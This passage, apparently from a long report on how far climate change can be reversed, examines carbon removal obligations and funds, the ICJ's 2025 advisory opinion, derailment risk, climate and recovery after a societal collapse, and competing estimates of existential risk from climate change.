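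The main alternative is a public fund. Governments could invest part of their carbon tax revenue to pay for later removal. Bednar and colleagues calculate that such a fund would peak at roughly 100% of world output, so a government in a crisis would be very tempted to spend it. During the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, government debt in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose by about 13 percentage points of output. If those governments had had a removal fund, some might have spent it instead of borrowing.

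Neither arrangement exists yet. A government could introduce obligations alone, but some polluters might then move abroad. When IIASA (2021) announced the proposal, co-author Michael Obersteiner said the system would need some years of pilot testing to run smoothly. So little of the carbon budget for 1.5°C is left that obligations tied to that limit would have to start almost immediately.

The obligations also leave a large gap because they cover only emissions beyond the budget for the chosen limit. In the best case for halting sea-level rise, warming still has to fall from 1.5°C to about 0.5°C after the companies have met their obligations. That requires removing roughly another 2,200 billion tonnes, to undo emissions that no one is obliged to remove. Many of the companies and some of the states that produced those emissions no longer exist.

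### The International Court of Justice on long-term harm

International law might eventually make states responsible for that remaining work. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave its opinion on what states owe each other on climate change (*Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, United Nations, 2025). The opinion does not itself bind states, but it is an authoritative account of the law that does.

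The court found unanimously that states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent activities under their control from causing significant harm to the climate. They must consider long-term risks, and take more care the more likely and serious the harm is. A state that breaks its obligations still has to fulfil them. The court gave the example of the duty to preserve and improve the forests and other sinks that absorb greenhouse gases.

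In their 2026 paper, Bednar and colleagues argue that rising seas and thawing permafrost clearly count as significant harm, and that preventing this harm means halting both at the lowest level still attainable. They do not think the law would require reversing them, because reversal would be very slow or impossible and coastal cities would already have paid for defences against the higher sea. Since halting them takes centuries of net carbon removal, they see a "plausible legal trajectory" towards a duty to provide it.

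The argument is reasonable, but it goes well beyond what the court decided. The court's formal conclusions set no amount or date for net-negative emissions. The care a state owes depends partly on its means and the cost of the technology, so a government could argue that large-scale removal is too expensive or too risky. Bednar and colleagues accept that the court addressed the question of time only indirectly.

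Enforcement would also be difficult. Any state may object when another breaks these obligations, but a state seeking compensation must show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and its own losses. The judges acknowledged that restoring the earlier situation may be impossible, because environmental harm is often hard to reverse. They said international law has "an important but ultimately limited role". The opinion gives governments and campaigners a better legal argument for removal, but provides no budget or agency to carry it out.

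### When damage drains the means of repair

Climate change could weaken the society that has to reverse it. Laybourn, Evans and Dyke (2023), in *Derailment risk*, use the term "derailment risk" for the danger that the effects of climate change undermine efforts to deal with its causes. The process can feed on itself:

1. Warming causes floods, failed harvests and other damage.
2. Governments spend more money, labour and attention on emergencies, and hardship may turn voters against climate policy or against cooperation with other countries.
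3. Less is left for cutting emissions, adapting and removing carbon.
4. The planet warms further or cools more slowly, which causes more damage.

Their main example is a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. They cite an OECD study in which a collapse alone would make nearly a quarter of the land now used to grow wheat unsuitable for it. The losses would be much larger if the planet had also warmed by 2.5°C. Governments struggling to feed their populations would probably put carbon removal aside. The example shows how derailment might happen, but not how likely it is, and most evidence suggests the circulation would recover if the planet cooled.

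A later project found an example in Spain. In 2024, a year's rain fell on parts of the Valencia region in eight hours, and the floods killed more than 200 people. According to the University of Exeter, the populist party Vox, which opposes climate action, blamed "climate fanaticism", falsely claiming that protecting river ecosystems had left people less protected. Support for Vox then rose in the polls. This fits the theory, but many voters already distrusted the government, and a rise in the polls after one flood does not show that the flood weakened climate policy in the long run.

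Disasters can also prompt action. Laybourn and colleagues cite evidence that people become more likely to vote for climate policies after experiencing natural disasters. Cheaper clean technology can strengthen the effect, because voters who want action then have less to lose from it. The Exeter researchers also point to energy-efficient houses that survived the Los Angeles wildfires, which show that one measure can both cut emissions and protect people. This example doesn't show that disasters lead governments to adopt such measures.

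Nobody knows which effect is stronger. Laybourn and colleagues put a question mark on this link in their diagram because they found too little research on the overall effect. Their model maps causes without quantifying them. The later project, described in the Strategic Climate Risks Initiative's *Managing Derailment Risk*, held twenty workshops with experts and practitioners, which are better suited to finding possible risks than to measuring them.

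A rough calculation suggests that only lasting political change could do much harm. Suppose a disaster cut a removal programme of 10 billion tonnes a year by a quarter for ten years. The 25 billion tonnes not removed would leave the planet only about 0.01°C warmer. If voters responded by abandoning the programme for 50 years, the difference would be more than 0.2°C, plus the effect of any new emissions. Derailment is also more dangerous before net zero than after it, because the planet keeps warming while emissions continue.

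### Tasks that have lasted for centuries

Dutch water management is probably the best-known example of a public task that has outlived many governments. In the Middle Ages, landowners in the low-lying Netherlands organised themselves into water boards to maintain dikes and drain fields, and some boards trace their history to the 13th century. The boards survived wars, a French occupation and several constitutions, and still hold elections and raise their own taxes. Their history shows that a task can continue for centuries without a stable national government, as long as local people keep organising it.

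Dutch history provides some evidence that shocks prompt action. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the national government built a much larger system of dams and barriers.

The comparison between dike maintenance and carbon removal fails because a dike protects the people who pay for it. If landowners neglected their section, the next storm could flood their neighbours' fields as well as their own, so the neighbours had good reason to make them pay. A country that neglected carbon removal would save money at once, while the damage would appear slowly all over the world.

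Nuclear waste is a closer match in some ways, because it stays dangerous for thousands of years and later generations inherit it. In the United States, power companies began paying the federal government in 1983 to take away their spent fuel. The government was due to start collecting it in 1998 but missed the deadline, and later stopped work on the planned site in Nevada. Courts have since ordered it to pay the companies billions of dollars in damages, yet the fuel still has no permanent site. Carbon removal obligations could fail in the same way, with valid contracts and payments but no removal. Finland has done better, building a deep repository with money its nuclear companies set aside.

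Bednar and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper that a removal fund could collect too little money, as funds for dismantling nuclear reactors have done. They cite a 2016 Reuters report that the European Union was €118 billion short. The cost of removing carbon a century from now is much harder to predict than the cost of dismantling a reactor.

Nuclear waste disposal also has an end point, since engineers design repositories to be eventually sealed and left alone. That makes it a useful model for looking after stored CO2, but not for capturing billions of tonnes a year, which would need workers, energy and new equipment for as long as it continued.

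Financial promises can last a long time too. Norway's oil fund has grown to more than 250% of the country's annual output, so a government can build up savings on this scale without spending them all. But the fund dates only from the 1990s, and it belongs to one rich country whose citizens will benefit from it. Britain has a much longer record. In 2015 it finished repaying a group of government bonds, some of which refinanced debts from the 18th century. By then, inflation had wiped out most of the bonds' real value, but it would not shrink a debt measured in tonnes of CO2.

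## What happens to the climate if society collapses first?

If industrial society collapsed with no solar geoengineering under way, the planet would probably warm by another 0.1–0.3°C over about a decade, as the pollution that cools it cleared. Over the following decades it would probably cool to slightly below its temperature before the collapse, as methane broke down, but most of the warming from CO2 would last for centuries. Most of the CO2 that people had already removed would stay out of the air, so a society that recovered could resume the work roughly where it stopped.

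Societal collapse means a large and lasting loss of population, organisation and technical capacity across much of the world. Carbon removal depends on trade, the flow of information and the coordination of people, and *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting collapse, lists a decline in each among the signs.

A collapse would have to be deep to end emissions. If a tenth of today's population survived and emitted as much per person as people do now, they would add 4.3 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, enough to warm the planet by about 0.2°C per century. Survivors without working mines, refineries and power stations would emit much less.

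### The first decades

Sulphur particles from power stations, factories and ships cool the climate, but they last only about a week in the air, according to UC Riverside (2025). Most would therefore disappear within weeks of a sudden collapse, while the amount of CO2 would hardly have changed.

The Covid-19 lockdowns provided a small test. *Aerosol demasking enhances climate warming over South Asia* reports that the region's particle pollution fell by as much as 18%, which added 1.4 watts per square metre of heating. For comparison, all human influences now add about 3.1 watts per square metre, averaged over the planet. East Asia cut its sulphur dioxide emissions more slowly, by about 75% in some 15 years, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Air Pollution Cuts in East Asia Likely Accelerated Global Warming*.

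Hausfather (2025), in *How human-caused aerosols are ‘masking’ global warming*, estimates that particle pollution still offsets about 0.5°C of warming. Sulphur causes most of this cooling, but its effect could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9°C. Samset, Sand and colleagues (2018), in *Climate Impacts From a Removal of Anthropogenic Aerosol Emissions*, had a higher estimate. They found that removing all human-made particles would warm the surface by 0.5–1.1°C and increase rainfall by 2.0–4.6%. Some of that cooling has since disappeared, partly because ships switched to low-sulphur fuel in 2020.

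The net warming after a collapse would be smaller, because emissions of methane and other short-lived greenhouse gases would fall too. *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5 °C warming* (Smith, Forster and colleagues, 2019) tested this by ending all human emissions at once in about 310 versions of the FaIR climate model. In three-quarters of the runs, the temperature peaked no more than 0.25°C above its starting level, but in 9% it rose by more than 0.4°C. By 2100, 82% of the runs were cooler than at the start. The model left out thawing permafrost and dying forests, which could add to the warming.

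In a real collapse, abandoned coal mines and gas wells would keep leaking some methane, and survivors would burn more wood, whose smoke contains both cooling and warming particles. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could cool the planet for about ten years before any warming from the collapse appeared. In most scenarios, the air becomes cleaner during this century, so a collapse in 2100 would probably unmask less warming than one today.

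After those first decades, the survivors would live with the remaining CO2. Suppose society collapsed in 2100, when the planet had warmed by 2.8°C. If that warming then fell by 30% over 1,000 years, as in Joos and colleagues' pulse experiment, the planet in 3100 would still be about 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, or a few tenths of a degree less once the warming from methane had faded. The sea would keep rising for much of that time. It would also keep losing oxygen, as *A committed fourfold increase in ocean oxygen loss* describes.

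### Could forests take the carbon back?

The closest historical case is the depopulation of the Americas after 1492, when epidemics and violence following European contact killed most of the Indigenous population. Forest and other wild plants spread over abandoned farmland. Koch and colleagues estimate, according to Eos, that this regrowth covered more than 56 million hectares, nearly the area of Texas, within a few decades and could have lowered CO2 by 3.5 ppm.

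Air bubbles in Antarctic ice record past changes in the atmosphere. One widely used ice core, from Law Dome, shows a sharp fall in CO2 of about 10 ppm that ends around 1610. Some researchers proposed this dip as a marker for the start of the Anthropocene, a suggested geological epoch of human influence. *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact* (King, Bauska and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from a second core, Skytrain, and compares them with a third.

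Neither of the other cores shows the dip. Air mixes within the snow before bubbles seal, which blurs the record more at the other two sites than at Law Dome. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers blurred the Law Dome data to match. The dip remained clearly visible, so they concluded that a few faulty measurements had probably produced it. The three records together show a gentler decline of about 0.5 ppm per decade between 1516 and 1670, or roughly 7 ppm in all.

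Land-use models reproduce even this smaller decline only if they assume that each person had used a lot of land, about 7 hectares on average. A naturally cooling climate may also have contributed. *Non-uniform tropical forest responses to the ‘Columbian Exchange’* adds that forests responded differently from place to place. Whatever the cause, people now add 7 ppm of CO2 to the air in about three years.

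Forests could absorb more after a modern collapse because people now farm much more land. Koch and colleagues estimate that 56 million hectares took up about 27 billion tonnes of CO2. At the same rate per hectare, a billion hectares, about two-thirds of the world's cropland, would take up about 490 billion tonnes and cool the planet by roughly 0.2°C. Heat, drought, fire and survivors cutting wood for fuel could reduce that. Regrowth might offset much of the warming caused by the drop in pollution, but it would not undo 2 or 3°C of warming.

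### What would be left of a removal programme?

Suppose that warming would have reached 2.5°C, but people had removed enough CO2 to cool the planet by 0.5°C and were using solar geoengineering to mask another 0.5°C. The temperature would be 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level. If a collapse ended both programmes, the masked half-degree would return, much of it within ten years, bringing warming to about 2°C. The cooling from carbon removal would last because the removed CO2 would still be out of the air.

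A partial breakdown could be worse for the climate than a complete one. In a world that emits 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and removes 20 billion, the temperature would stay roughly level if both stopped. If the money for removal ran out but people kept burning fossil fuels, the emissions would warm the planet by about 0.2°C in 50 years.

How much of the removed carbon stayed in storage would depend on where people had put it:

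| Where the carbon is | Upkeep it needs | Likely result of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Solid minerals in basalt | None | Stays in the rock |
| Bicarbonate in seawater | None | Stays dissolved for many thousands of years |
| Biochar in soil | Little | Keeps decaying slowly |
| Fluid CO2 in deep rock | Monitoring and well repairs | Mostly stays, but faulty wells may leak |
| Forests | Protection from fire and felling | Shrink in some places and spread in others |
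| Farm soils | Careful farming | Lose carbon if survivors plough them more, but may gain it if abandoned |

A century of forestry at today's rate would store about 220 billion tonnes of CO2. If survivors burned or cleared half of those trees, the planet would warm by about 0.05°C. Leaks from underground stores could cause more warming because those stores could hold much more CO2. If people had filled them to the prudent storage limit of 1,460 billion tonnes and 0.1% escaped each year, about 380 billion tonnes would reach the air in 300 years and cause 0.17°C of warming. That leak rate is pessimistic for well-chosen sites, and even so, about three-quarters of the carbon would still be underground.

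### Interruptions in a simple model

A simple calculation shows how collapse could affect a long removal programme. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that the work takes 300 years and that the chance of collapse, *p*, is the same every year. The chance of finishing without an interruption is then

(1 − *p*)^300

This gives 97% if the yearly chance is 0.01%, 74% if it is 0.1%, and 22% if it is 0.5%.

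Nobody knows which of these values is closest. Industrial society has lasted about 250 years without a global collapse, but this is weak evidence about the yearly risk. Even at a constant risk of 0.5% a year, it would have had a 29% chance of lasting this long. The risk may also have changed, since nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 of those years.

The calculation so far treats any collapse as the end of the programme. Now suppose that society always recovers after *R* years and resumes removal, and that the temperature stays level in the meantime. The average time needed to finish is

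300 × (1 + *pR*) years

| Yearly chance of collapse | Finishes uninterrupted | Average time if recovery takes 100 years | If it takes 1,000 years | If it takes 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 303 years | 330 years | 450 years |
| 0.1% | 74% | 330 years | 600 years | 1,800 years |
| 0.5% | 22% | 450 years | 1,800 years | 7,800 years |

With a yearly risk of 0.5%, at least one collapse would probably interrupt the programme. Yet if each recovery took a century, the programme would finish in 450 years on average, sooner than in a much safer society that needed 1,000 years to recover from each collapse. Actual completion times could differ widely from the average. At a yearly risk of 0.1% and a recovery time of 5,000 years, about three in four programmes would finish in 300 years, and the rest would take more than 5,000 years.

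A longer interruption also exposes people and ice sheets to more extra heat. One measure of this is degree-years, the number of degrees above the target multiplied by the number of years. A programme that steadily cools the planet by 1°C to reach the target over 300 years accumulates 150 degree-years. If a collapse interrupts it halfway, with 0.5°C still to go, a 50-year interruption adds 25 degree-years and a 1,000-year interruption adds 500. A 5% chance of a 1,000-year interruption therefore adds as much heat, on average, as a certain 50-year interruption.

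The model leaves out several complications. Stored carbon could leak, ice sheets could pass thresholds while nobody was removing CO2, and a recovered society might not want to resume removal. It might also burn coal as it rebuilt. People had emitted a little over 200 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 by 1950, so repeating industrialisation up to that point would add about 0.1°C.

### How long might recovery take?

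In a sample of early societies studied by archaeologists, most recoveries from population decline took 100–500 years and the longest took 2,000, according to the literature review *How long until recovery after collapse* (Jehn, 2024). Societies that had declined more often tended to recover faster. Jehn suggests that modern society might recover more slowly because it has little experience of decline.

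A collapse to hunting and gathering would take much longer to reverse. Jehn roughly estimates that it would take 500–2,000 years to redevelop early farming, about 2,500 more to reach a pre-industrial society like those of early modern Europe, and another 500 to industrialise. The total is around 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400–8,500. People with books and surviving tools might recover faster.

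Luisa Rodriguez estimated recovery times in a draft written in 2019 and 2020 under the supervision of Lewis Dartnell, the scientist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology from scratch. Her best guess is that farming societies would need 10,000 years to industrialise if history ran again. She then assumes that surviving knowledge and equipment would make this 3 to 90 times faster, which gives about 110 to 3,300 years. That is close to the draft's optimistic range of 100–3,700 years. The pessimistic range is 1,000–33,000 years.

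Much of the case for a faster recovery rests on books. Books could last for centuries in a dry climate, and Rodriguez counts around 80,000 of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. But people have lost skills even with examples in front of them. For many centuries, Europeans could see the Pantheon in Rome but mostly did not know how to build in concrete as the Romans had.

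Rodriguez puts the chance of eventual recovery at 97–99.99%. This figure counts only the risk that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, would wipe out humanity before it recovered, and assumes that survivors would otherwise succeed. Rodriguez calls the draft incomplete and probably wrong in places, and later came to think that lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely.

In a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, the researcher Haydn Belfield also called both extinction after a collapse and a permanent failure to recover unlikely. The video summarises a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who takes a similar view. These opinions are not independent, because Rodriguez drew heavily on conversations with Dartnell and Belfield, and MacAskill advised the project.

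The historical evidence for any of these estimates is weak. When early societies collapsed, their neighbours still had crops, tools and skills, whereas a global collapse might leave few places unharmed. Early populations could also recover without rebuilding anything as complex as a carbon removal industry. Farming began independently in several regions, but industrialisation began independently only once, and historians disagree about whether Roman Italy or Song China came close to industrialising.

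### Would survivors have enough fuel?

Modern industry needs intense heat to smelt metal and to make glass, cement and fertiliser, and most of that heat comes from fossil fuels. In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell (2015) asks whether a society could industrialise without them. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight, but they depend on the weather and cannot easily reach blast-furnace temperatures. Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* quotes Dartnell's conclusion that there are few good options except burning something.

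That fuel could be charcoal, which Brazil still uses to smelt some of its iron. According to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, Dartnell's best suggestion is a mixture of wood fuel and renewable electricity, which he thinks might work but would be extremely difficult. A society that relied on wood would need large forests, which would compete with farms for land.

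Fossil fuels are unlikely to run out soon, however. Rodriguez notes that one surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. Survivors could dig such coal without advanced technology, at least if they lived near it or could transport it. MacAskill is optimistic about recovery unless people have used up the fossil fuels, and he sees that risk as another reason to stop burning coal. Cutting emissions would then leave survivors with more fuel as well as a cooler planet.

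### Would the climate be too hot?

Farming emerged in several parts of the world after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that it needs a fairly stable climate. Rodriguez became more pessimistic mainly because extreme, long-lasting warming could make farming much harder than it was for those first farmers.

MacAskill finds it hard to see how warming could directly cause civilisation to collapse. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes him arguing that the tropics would suffer badly, but that temperate regions would suffer less and frozen land further north would become available. This also suggests that some survivors of a collapse could farm. But MacAskill relies partly on rich countries being able to adapt, and a collapse would take away much of the wealth, trade and plant breeding needed to do so. Newly thawed land may also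 have poor soil.

At 2 or 3°C of warming, many temperate regions would probably remain suitable for farming, so heat alone seems unlikely to prevent recovery permanently. There is much less reason for confidence at 6°C, which could happen if people burned most of the world's fossil carbon. Heat could also do lasting harm by slowing recovery. In the example of a programme interrupted with 0.5°C still to go, a recovery that took 1,000 years instead of 500 would add 250 degree-years, more than would have accumulated over the whole programme without the interruption.

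## How far does reversibility limit long-run damage?

Carbon removal could shorten the warm period from many thousands of years to a few centuries, which would greatly limit the long-run damage. It would not bring back extinct species, and it would not happen if climate change contributed to a collapse from which humanity never recovered the ability to remove carbon.

### The bounding argument

One line of reasoning sets an upper limit on how much climate change can harm the distant future:

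1. **Most of the future is far away.** Most of the people who could ever live would live more than a few centuries from now.
2. **A capable society can repair much of the damage.** Within those centuries, it could undo much of the warming.
3. **Only permanent changes reach most of the future.** Climate change therefore harms the far future mainly through what it makes permanent.

The claim about time is well supported. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) expects the Earth to remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. The *Supplementary Materials* to William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* include an estimate that at least 100 trillion people will live in the future even if humanity never leaves the Earth, compared with about 100 billion who have lived so far. A more speculative estimate, which allows for settling space, is 10^30 future people.

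Suppose that 130 million people are born each year, roughly as now, and that warming makes each life 5% worse. The 5% is invented. The table compares this loss with a small risk of losing the whole future, using the estimate of 100 trillion lives.

| Loss | Equivalent number of lives |
|---|---|
| Life is 5% worse for 1,000 years | 6.5 billion |
| Life is 5% worse for 200 years, until people reverse the warming | 1.3 billion |
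| A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the whole future | 100 billion |
| A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the whole future | 1 billion |

A thousand years of warming would affect about 130 billion people, more than have ever lived. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, it matters far more than a millennium of ordinary harm, but at 1 in 100,000 the ordinary harm is larger, even if people reverse the warming within 200 years. The bounding argument therefore does not show that temporary damage is unimportant, although with 10^30 future lives either risk would outweigh everything else.

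The argument depends most on the premise about a capable society. Even if nobody removed any carbon, natural processes would take up nearly all of it within several hundred thousand years, roughly a thousandth of the time Ord expects the Earth to stay habitable. Over that habitable time, whether people survive and flourish matters more than whether they ever build a carbon removal industry. "Much of the warming" also has a limit, since known methods might undo only about 1.4°C over three centuries, even with looser rules on storage.

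### Ord, MacAskill and Halstead on existential risk

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 6 from all causes together.

Ord knows of no plausible way for climate change to end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation. Even in models with about 20°C of warming, substantial areas stay habitable. His estimate of a 1 in 1,000 risk mainly reflects the chance that the models have missed something. Scientists did not identify nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, until the early 1980s, although nuclear weapons had existed since 1945. The planet may also be warming faster now than ever before, so past hot periods are only partly reassuring.

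Ord's estimate covers a single century. If the planet stayed hot and the risk stayed the same, it would grow to

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

over 10,000 years. If people reversed the warming within 300 years, the total would be about 0.3%. The larger figure is probably too high, because people who had lived with the heat for 1,000 years would have good evidence that they could survive it. Still, reversal could reduce existential risk as well as ordinary harm, simply by shortening the time spent in danger.

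Craig Segall and Ben Margetts (2026), managers at the advocacy group Climate Hub, quote Ord in *The Precipice* as saying that geoengineering needs very careful governance but may be useful. Ord adds that using it as a last resort "could lower overall existential risk", even if it is riskier than climate change itself. This is possible because people would use it only in the worst cases.

MacAskill worries more about whether the world will finish cutting emissions. According to Segall and Margetts, *What We Owe the Future* puts the chance that decarbonisation gets stuck at "about one in three". If it did, reversal might never begin. MacAskill doubts that warming could directly cause a collapse, but he does not dismiss climate policy. Grace Clover notes in a 2022 review of the book that he treats decarbonisation as the yardstick for all action for the long-term future.

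John Halstead, who researched climate change for MacAskill's book, estimates a much lower risk than Ord. In *Climate change and longtermism* (2022), Halstead's best guess is that climate change has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of indirectly causing an existential catastrophe, for example through war between major powers. Halstead struggles to get the indirect risk above 1 in 1,000, or the risk of extinction from direct effects above 1 in 100,000.

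Halstead's report gives three main reasons:

- **Less warming.** Current policies most likely lead to about 2.7°C. The chance of 4°C is around 5%, and the chance of 6°C is well below 1%, although it once seemed to be more than 10%.
- **No runaway heating.** Warming that fed on itself until the planet became uninhabitable would require at least 3,000 ppm of CO2. Burning all the recoverable fossil fuel would not produce that much.
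- **Rising incomes.** Studies that add up the damage in each part of the economy find that 4°C would lower world output by about 5%, while average income grows by several hundred per cent this century.

None of these reasons for the low estimate depends on anyone removing carbon later, though Halstead notes that CO2 levels will stay high "unless we suck the CO2 out".

Halstead describes one case in which reversal would probably come too late. Based on some models, cloud changes above 1,200 ppm of CO2 could add 8°C within years or decades, on top of the 5°C of warming already reached. Extreme heat could then last for millennia, which would make it much harder to recover from a pandemic or nuclear war. The air alone would hold about 7,000 billion tonnes more CO2 than before industrialisation, five times the prudent limit for underground storage. Halstead thinks it is now difficult to find a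 plausible path to such a concentration.

These estimates vary widely. In an earlier paper, *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, Halstead put the arguable environmental existential risk from climate change at anywhere from below 1% to 3.5%, and concluded that SAI would eliminate it. The upper figure is 3,500 times the later best guess for indirect risk. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but if the later one is right, SAI has much less existential risk to remove. Halstead makes only a tentative case for SAI research focused on security.

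### What forecasters expect

Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022) asked people with an excellent record on short-term predictions how likely climate change was to be a necessary cause of human extinction. Climate change would count even if its only role was helping to cause a war that killed everyone. The combined forecast was a 1% chance by 2100 and a 3% chance by 2300.

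A few forecasters account for most of the combined figure. Of the 26 who considered 2300, 21 gave a probability of 1% or less, with a median of 0.05%, and one gave 55%. If the combined figure is a simple average, the forecaster who gave 55% contributed about two of its three percentage points. For 2100, the median among those who answered 1% or less was 0.00055%, or about 1 in 180,000.

One forecaster showed how they arrived at a 0.048% chance of an extinction that would not happen without climate change. They guessed the chance of each kind of extinction and the share of those cases that would require climate change, then multiplied the two. For nuclear war, a 1 in 1,000 chance multiplied by 10% gives 0.01%.

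Some of the forecasters expected geoengineering or carbon capture to help. Another warned that SAI attempted in desperation could make things worse. Good Judgment reports that they regarded societal collapse as "another matter", and as the main reason to pay attention to extreme outcomes. Their low extinction estimates are therefore weak evidence about the chance of losing the society needed to remove the carbon.

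### Do these estimates leave out the most dangerous paths?

Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in "Climate Endgame" (2022) that researchers had neglected warming of 3°C or more, and that the greatest danger may come from crises spreading together. Famine could contribute to war, for instance, and war could interrupt trade in food. Kemp's *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* asks whether the combined effects of ecological threats in general could cause extinction.

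Critics also object that the low estimates address whether warming would make the Earth uninhabitable, rather than whether it threatens humanity's future. *Existential Change*, a book chapter, says some writers choose the first question because it is easier to answer. People could lose their institutions long before they ran out of habitable land. The chapter also finds definitions based on humanity's "potential" too vague to settle the matter.

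Economic models do not fill this gap. *The most important climate change uncertainty*, a post on an online forum, points out that a model without war or mass migration cannot estimate how likely they are to cause a collapse. The writer accepts that this is no reason to think the risk is very high. Halstead acknowledges that the models of economic damage leave out tipping points and conflict, and estimates the risk of war separately. That answers part of the objection, but Halstead concedes that there is essentially no research on many of the quantities involved.

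The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2022), in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, argues that this literature leaves readers with a "rosy picture of the climate crisis". Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. A commenter on the article replies that the works Torres criticises predict poverty, hunger and many deaths. The reply is fair, but someone who mainly remembers "1 in 100,000" could still conclude that the problem is minor.

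Another comment below Torres's article points out a mistake in MacAskill's claim that even 15°C of warming would not push temperatures past the lethal limits for crops in most regions. Those limits are about 45–47°C, but heat of about 30–34°C during flowering can destroy nearly the whole harvest. This is a good reason to distrust the claim that farming would survive that much warming. It is a weaker reason to raise estimates of existential risk, because Halstead expects about 7°C of warming even if people burned all the recoverable fossil fuels.

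The critics are right that nobody has good evidence about how crises combine. This lack of evidence is a better reason to widen the range of estimates than to adopt any particular higher number.

### Would a 1% chance of collapse double the risk?

Segall and Margetts offer a number. They suppose a 2% chance that 3°C of warming is enough to cause civilisation to collapse, and a 50% chance of reaching 3°C. Together these give

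0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1%

They conclude that this "approximately doubles the total existential risk estimate", without saying which estimate they mean. The 50% is reasonable, given that UNEP projects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, but the 2% is an assumption.

Adding 1 percentage point doubles a total only if it started at about 1%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster in a 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at about 1%. The median expert estimated 6%.

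| Starting estimate | Before | After adding 1 point | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All extinction risk, median superforecaster | 1% | 2% | 2 times |
| All extinction risk, median expert | 6% | 7% | 1.2 times |
| All existential risk, Ord | 16.7% | 17.7% | 1.06 times |
| Climate change alone, Ord | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11 times |
| Climate change alone, Halstead (indirect) | 0.001% | about 1% | about 1,000 times |

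These additions are valid only if every collapse is an existential catastrophe, and a collapse that people recover from is not one. Rodriguez's estimate of a 97–99.99% chance of recovery leaves a 0.01–3% chance that a collapse is permanent. Multiplying that by the 1% chance of collapse gives an existential risk of 0.0001–0.03%, well below Ord's 0.1%. One collapse in ten would have to be permanent to match Ord's figure.

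That is possible, because the survivors would have to rebuild in a hotter climate than any earlier farming society faced. The calculation is therefore a reason to study collapse and recovery, but it does not show that total existential risk has doubled.

Segall and Margetts argue for what they call climate stabilisation, which means researching, monitoring and possibly using tools such as solar geoengineering and glacier engineering. They want governments to develop these options without yet deciding to deploy them. They accept that lasting stability would still require large-scale carbon removal. They estimate that the world spends less than $15 million a year on governance and advocacy in this field, compared with more than $1 trillion on climate change overall. They disclose that their own organisation works on these issues and would benefit from more funding.

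The case that the field is neglected is stronger than some of their numbers. They estimate about a 40% chance that Thwaites Glacier will raise sea level by more than half a metre this century, and from this they calculate an expected cost of $1.2–4 trillion. But they also say that the glacier could raise sea level by half a metre on its own, so a rise that large would mean losing nearly all of it within about 75 years. A much lower probability could still justify a feasibility study costing tens of millions of dollars.

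### Extinction outlasts the warming

Species extinction is the clearest exception to reversibility. This is consistent with the bounding argument, since part of its conclusion is that permanent changes matter most to the far future. People who use the argument to call climate change a temporary problem leave out that part.

How much the exception matters depends on why species are valuable. If they matter only for what they provide to people, a richer society might replace some of what it had lost, such as a medicine or pollination. If they also matter in themselves, no technology could make up for the loss. After past mass extinctions, life took millions of years to become as diverse again, and the species were different. A loss of diversity could therefore last thousands of times longer than warming that people reversed in 300 years.

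The loss of species would be among the longest-lasting effects people have had on the planet, even if it is not an existential catastrophe. A defender of the argument can reply that losing some species would not prevent a good human future, which is probably true of most individual species. The only way to limit the loss is to keep the peak temperature down, because cooling later helps only the species that have survived.

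### When damage and failure to repair come together

The worst outcomes require both severe warming and a society unable to reverse it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of both only if they are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance of severe warming and a 10% chance that society loses the ability to reverse it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 2%. But if severe warming raises the chance of losing that ability to 30%, the chance of both is 6%.

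There are good reasons to expect such a link. One of Good Judgment's forecasters listed three ways climate change could contribute to extinction. It could help start another disaster, make that disaster worse, or leave people less able to withstand it. Segall and Margetts add that governments busy with floods and migration would have less capacity to prevent pandemics or nuclear war. They are least certain about this part of their case because nobody has formally modelled it.

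Climate change may be what Ord calls a risk factor, something that makes other dangers worse even if it doesn't destroy humanity by itself. Ord estimates that removing any chance of war between great powers would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, from 1 in 6 (about 17%) to roughly 15%. Researchers have not agreed on a comparable estimate for climate change. Halstead thinks the indirect effects of climate change are small, because other causes of war between the major powers seem much more important.

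Disasters also sometimes increase support for climate policy. But the most severe warming would occur mainly in worlds that had already failed to cooperate on emissions, and those worlds would probably also be worse than average at removing carbon. Estimates that treat the ability to repair damage as independent of its severity are therefore likely to be too optimistic.

### Does the prospect of repair increase emissions?

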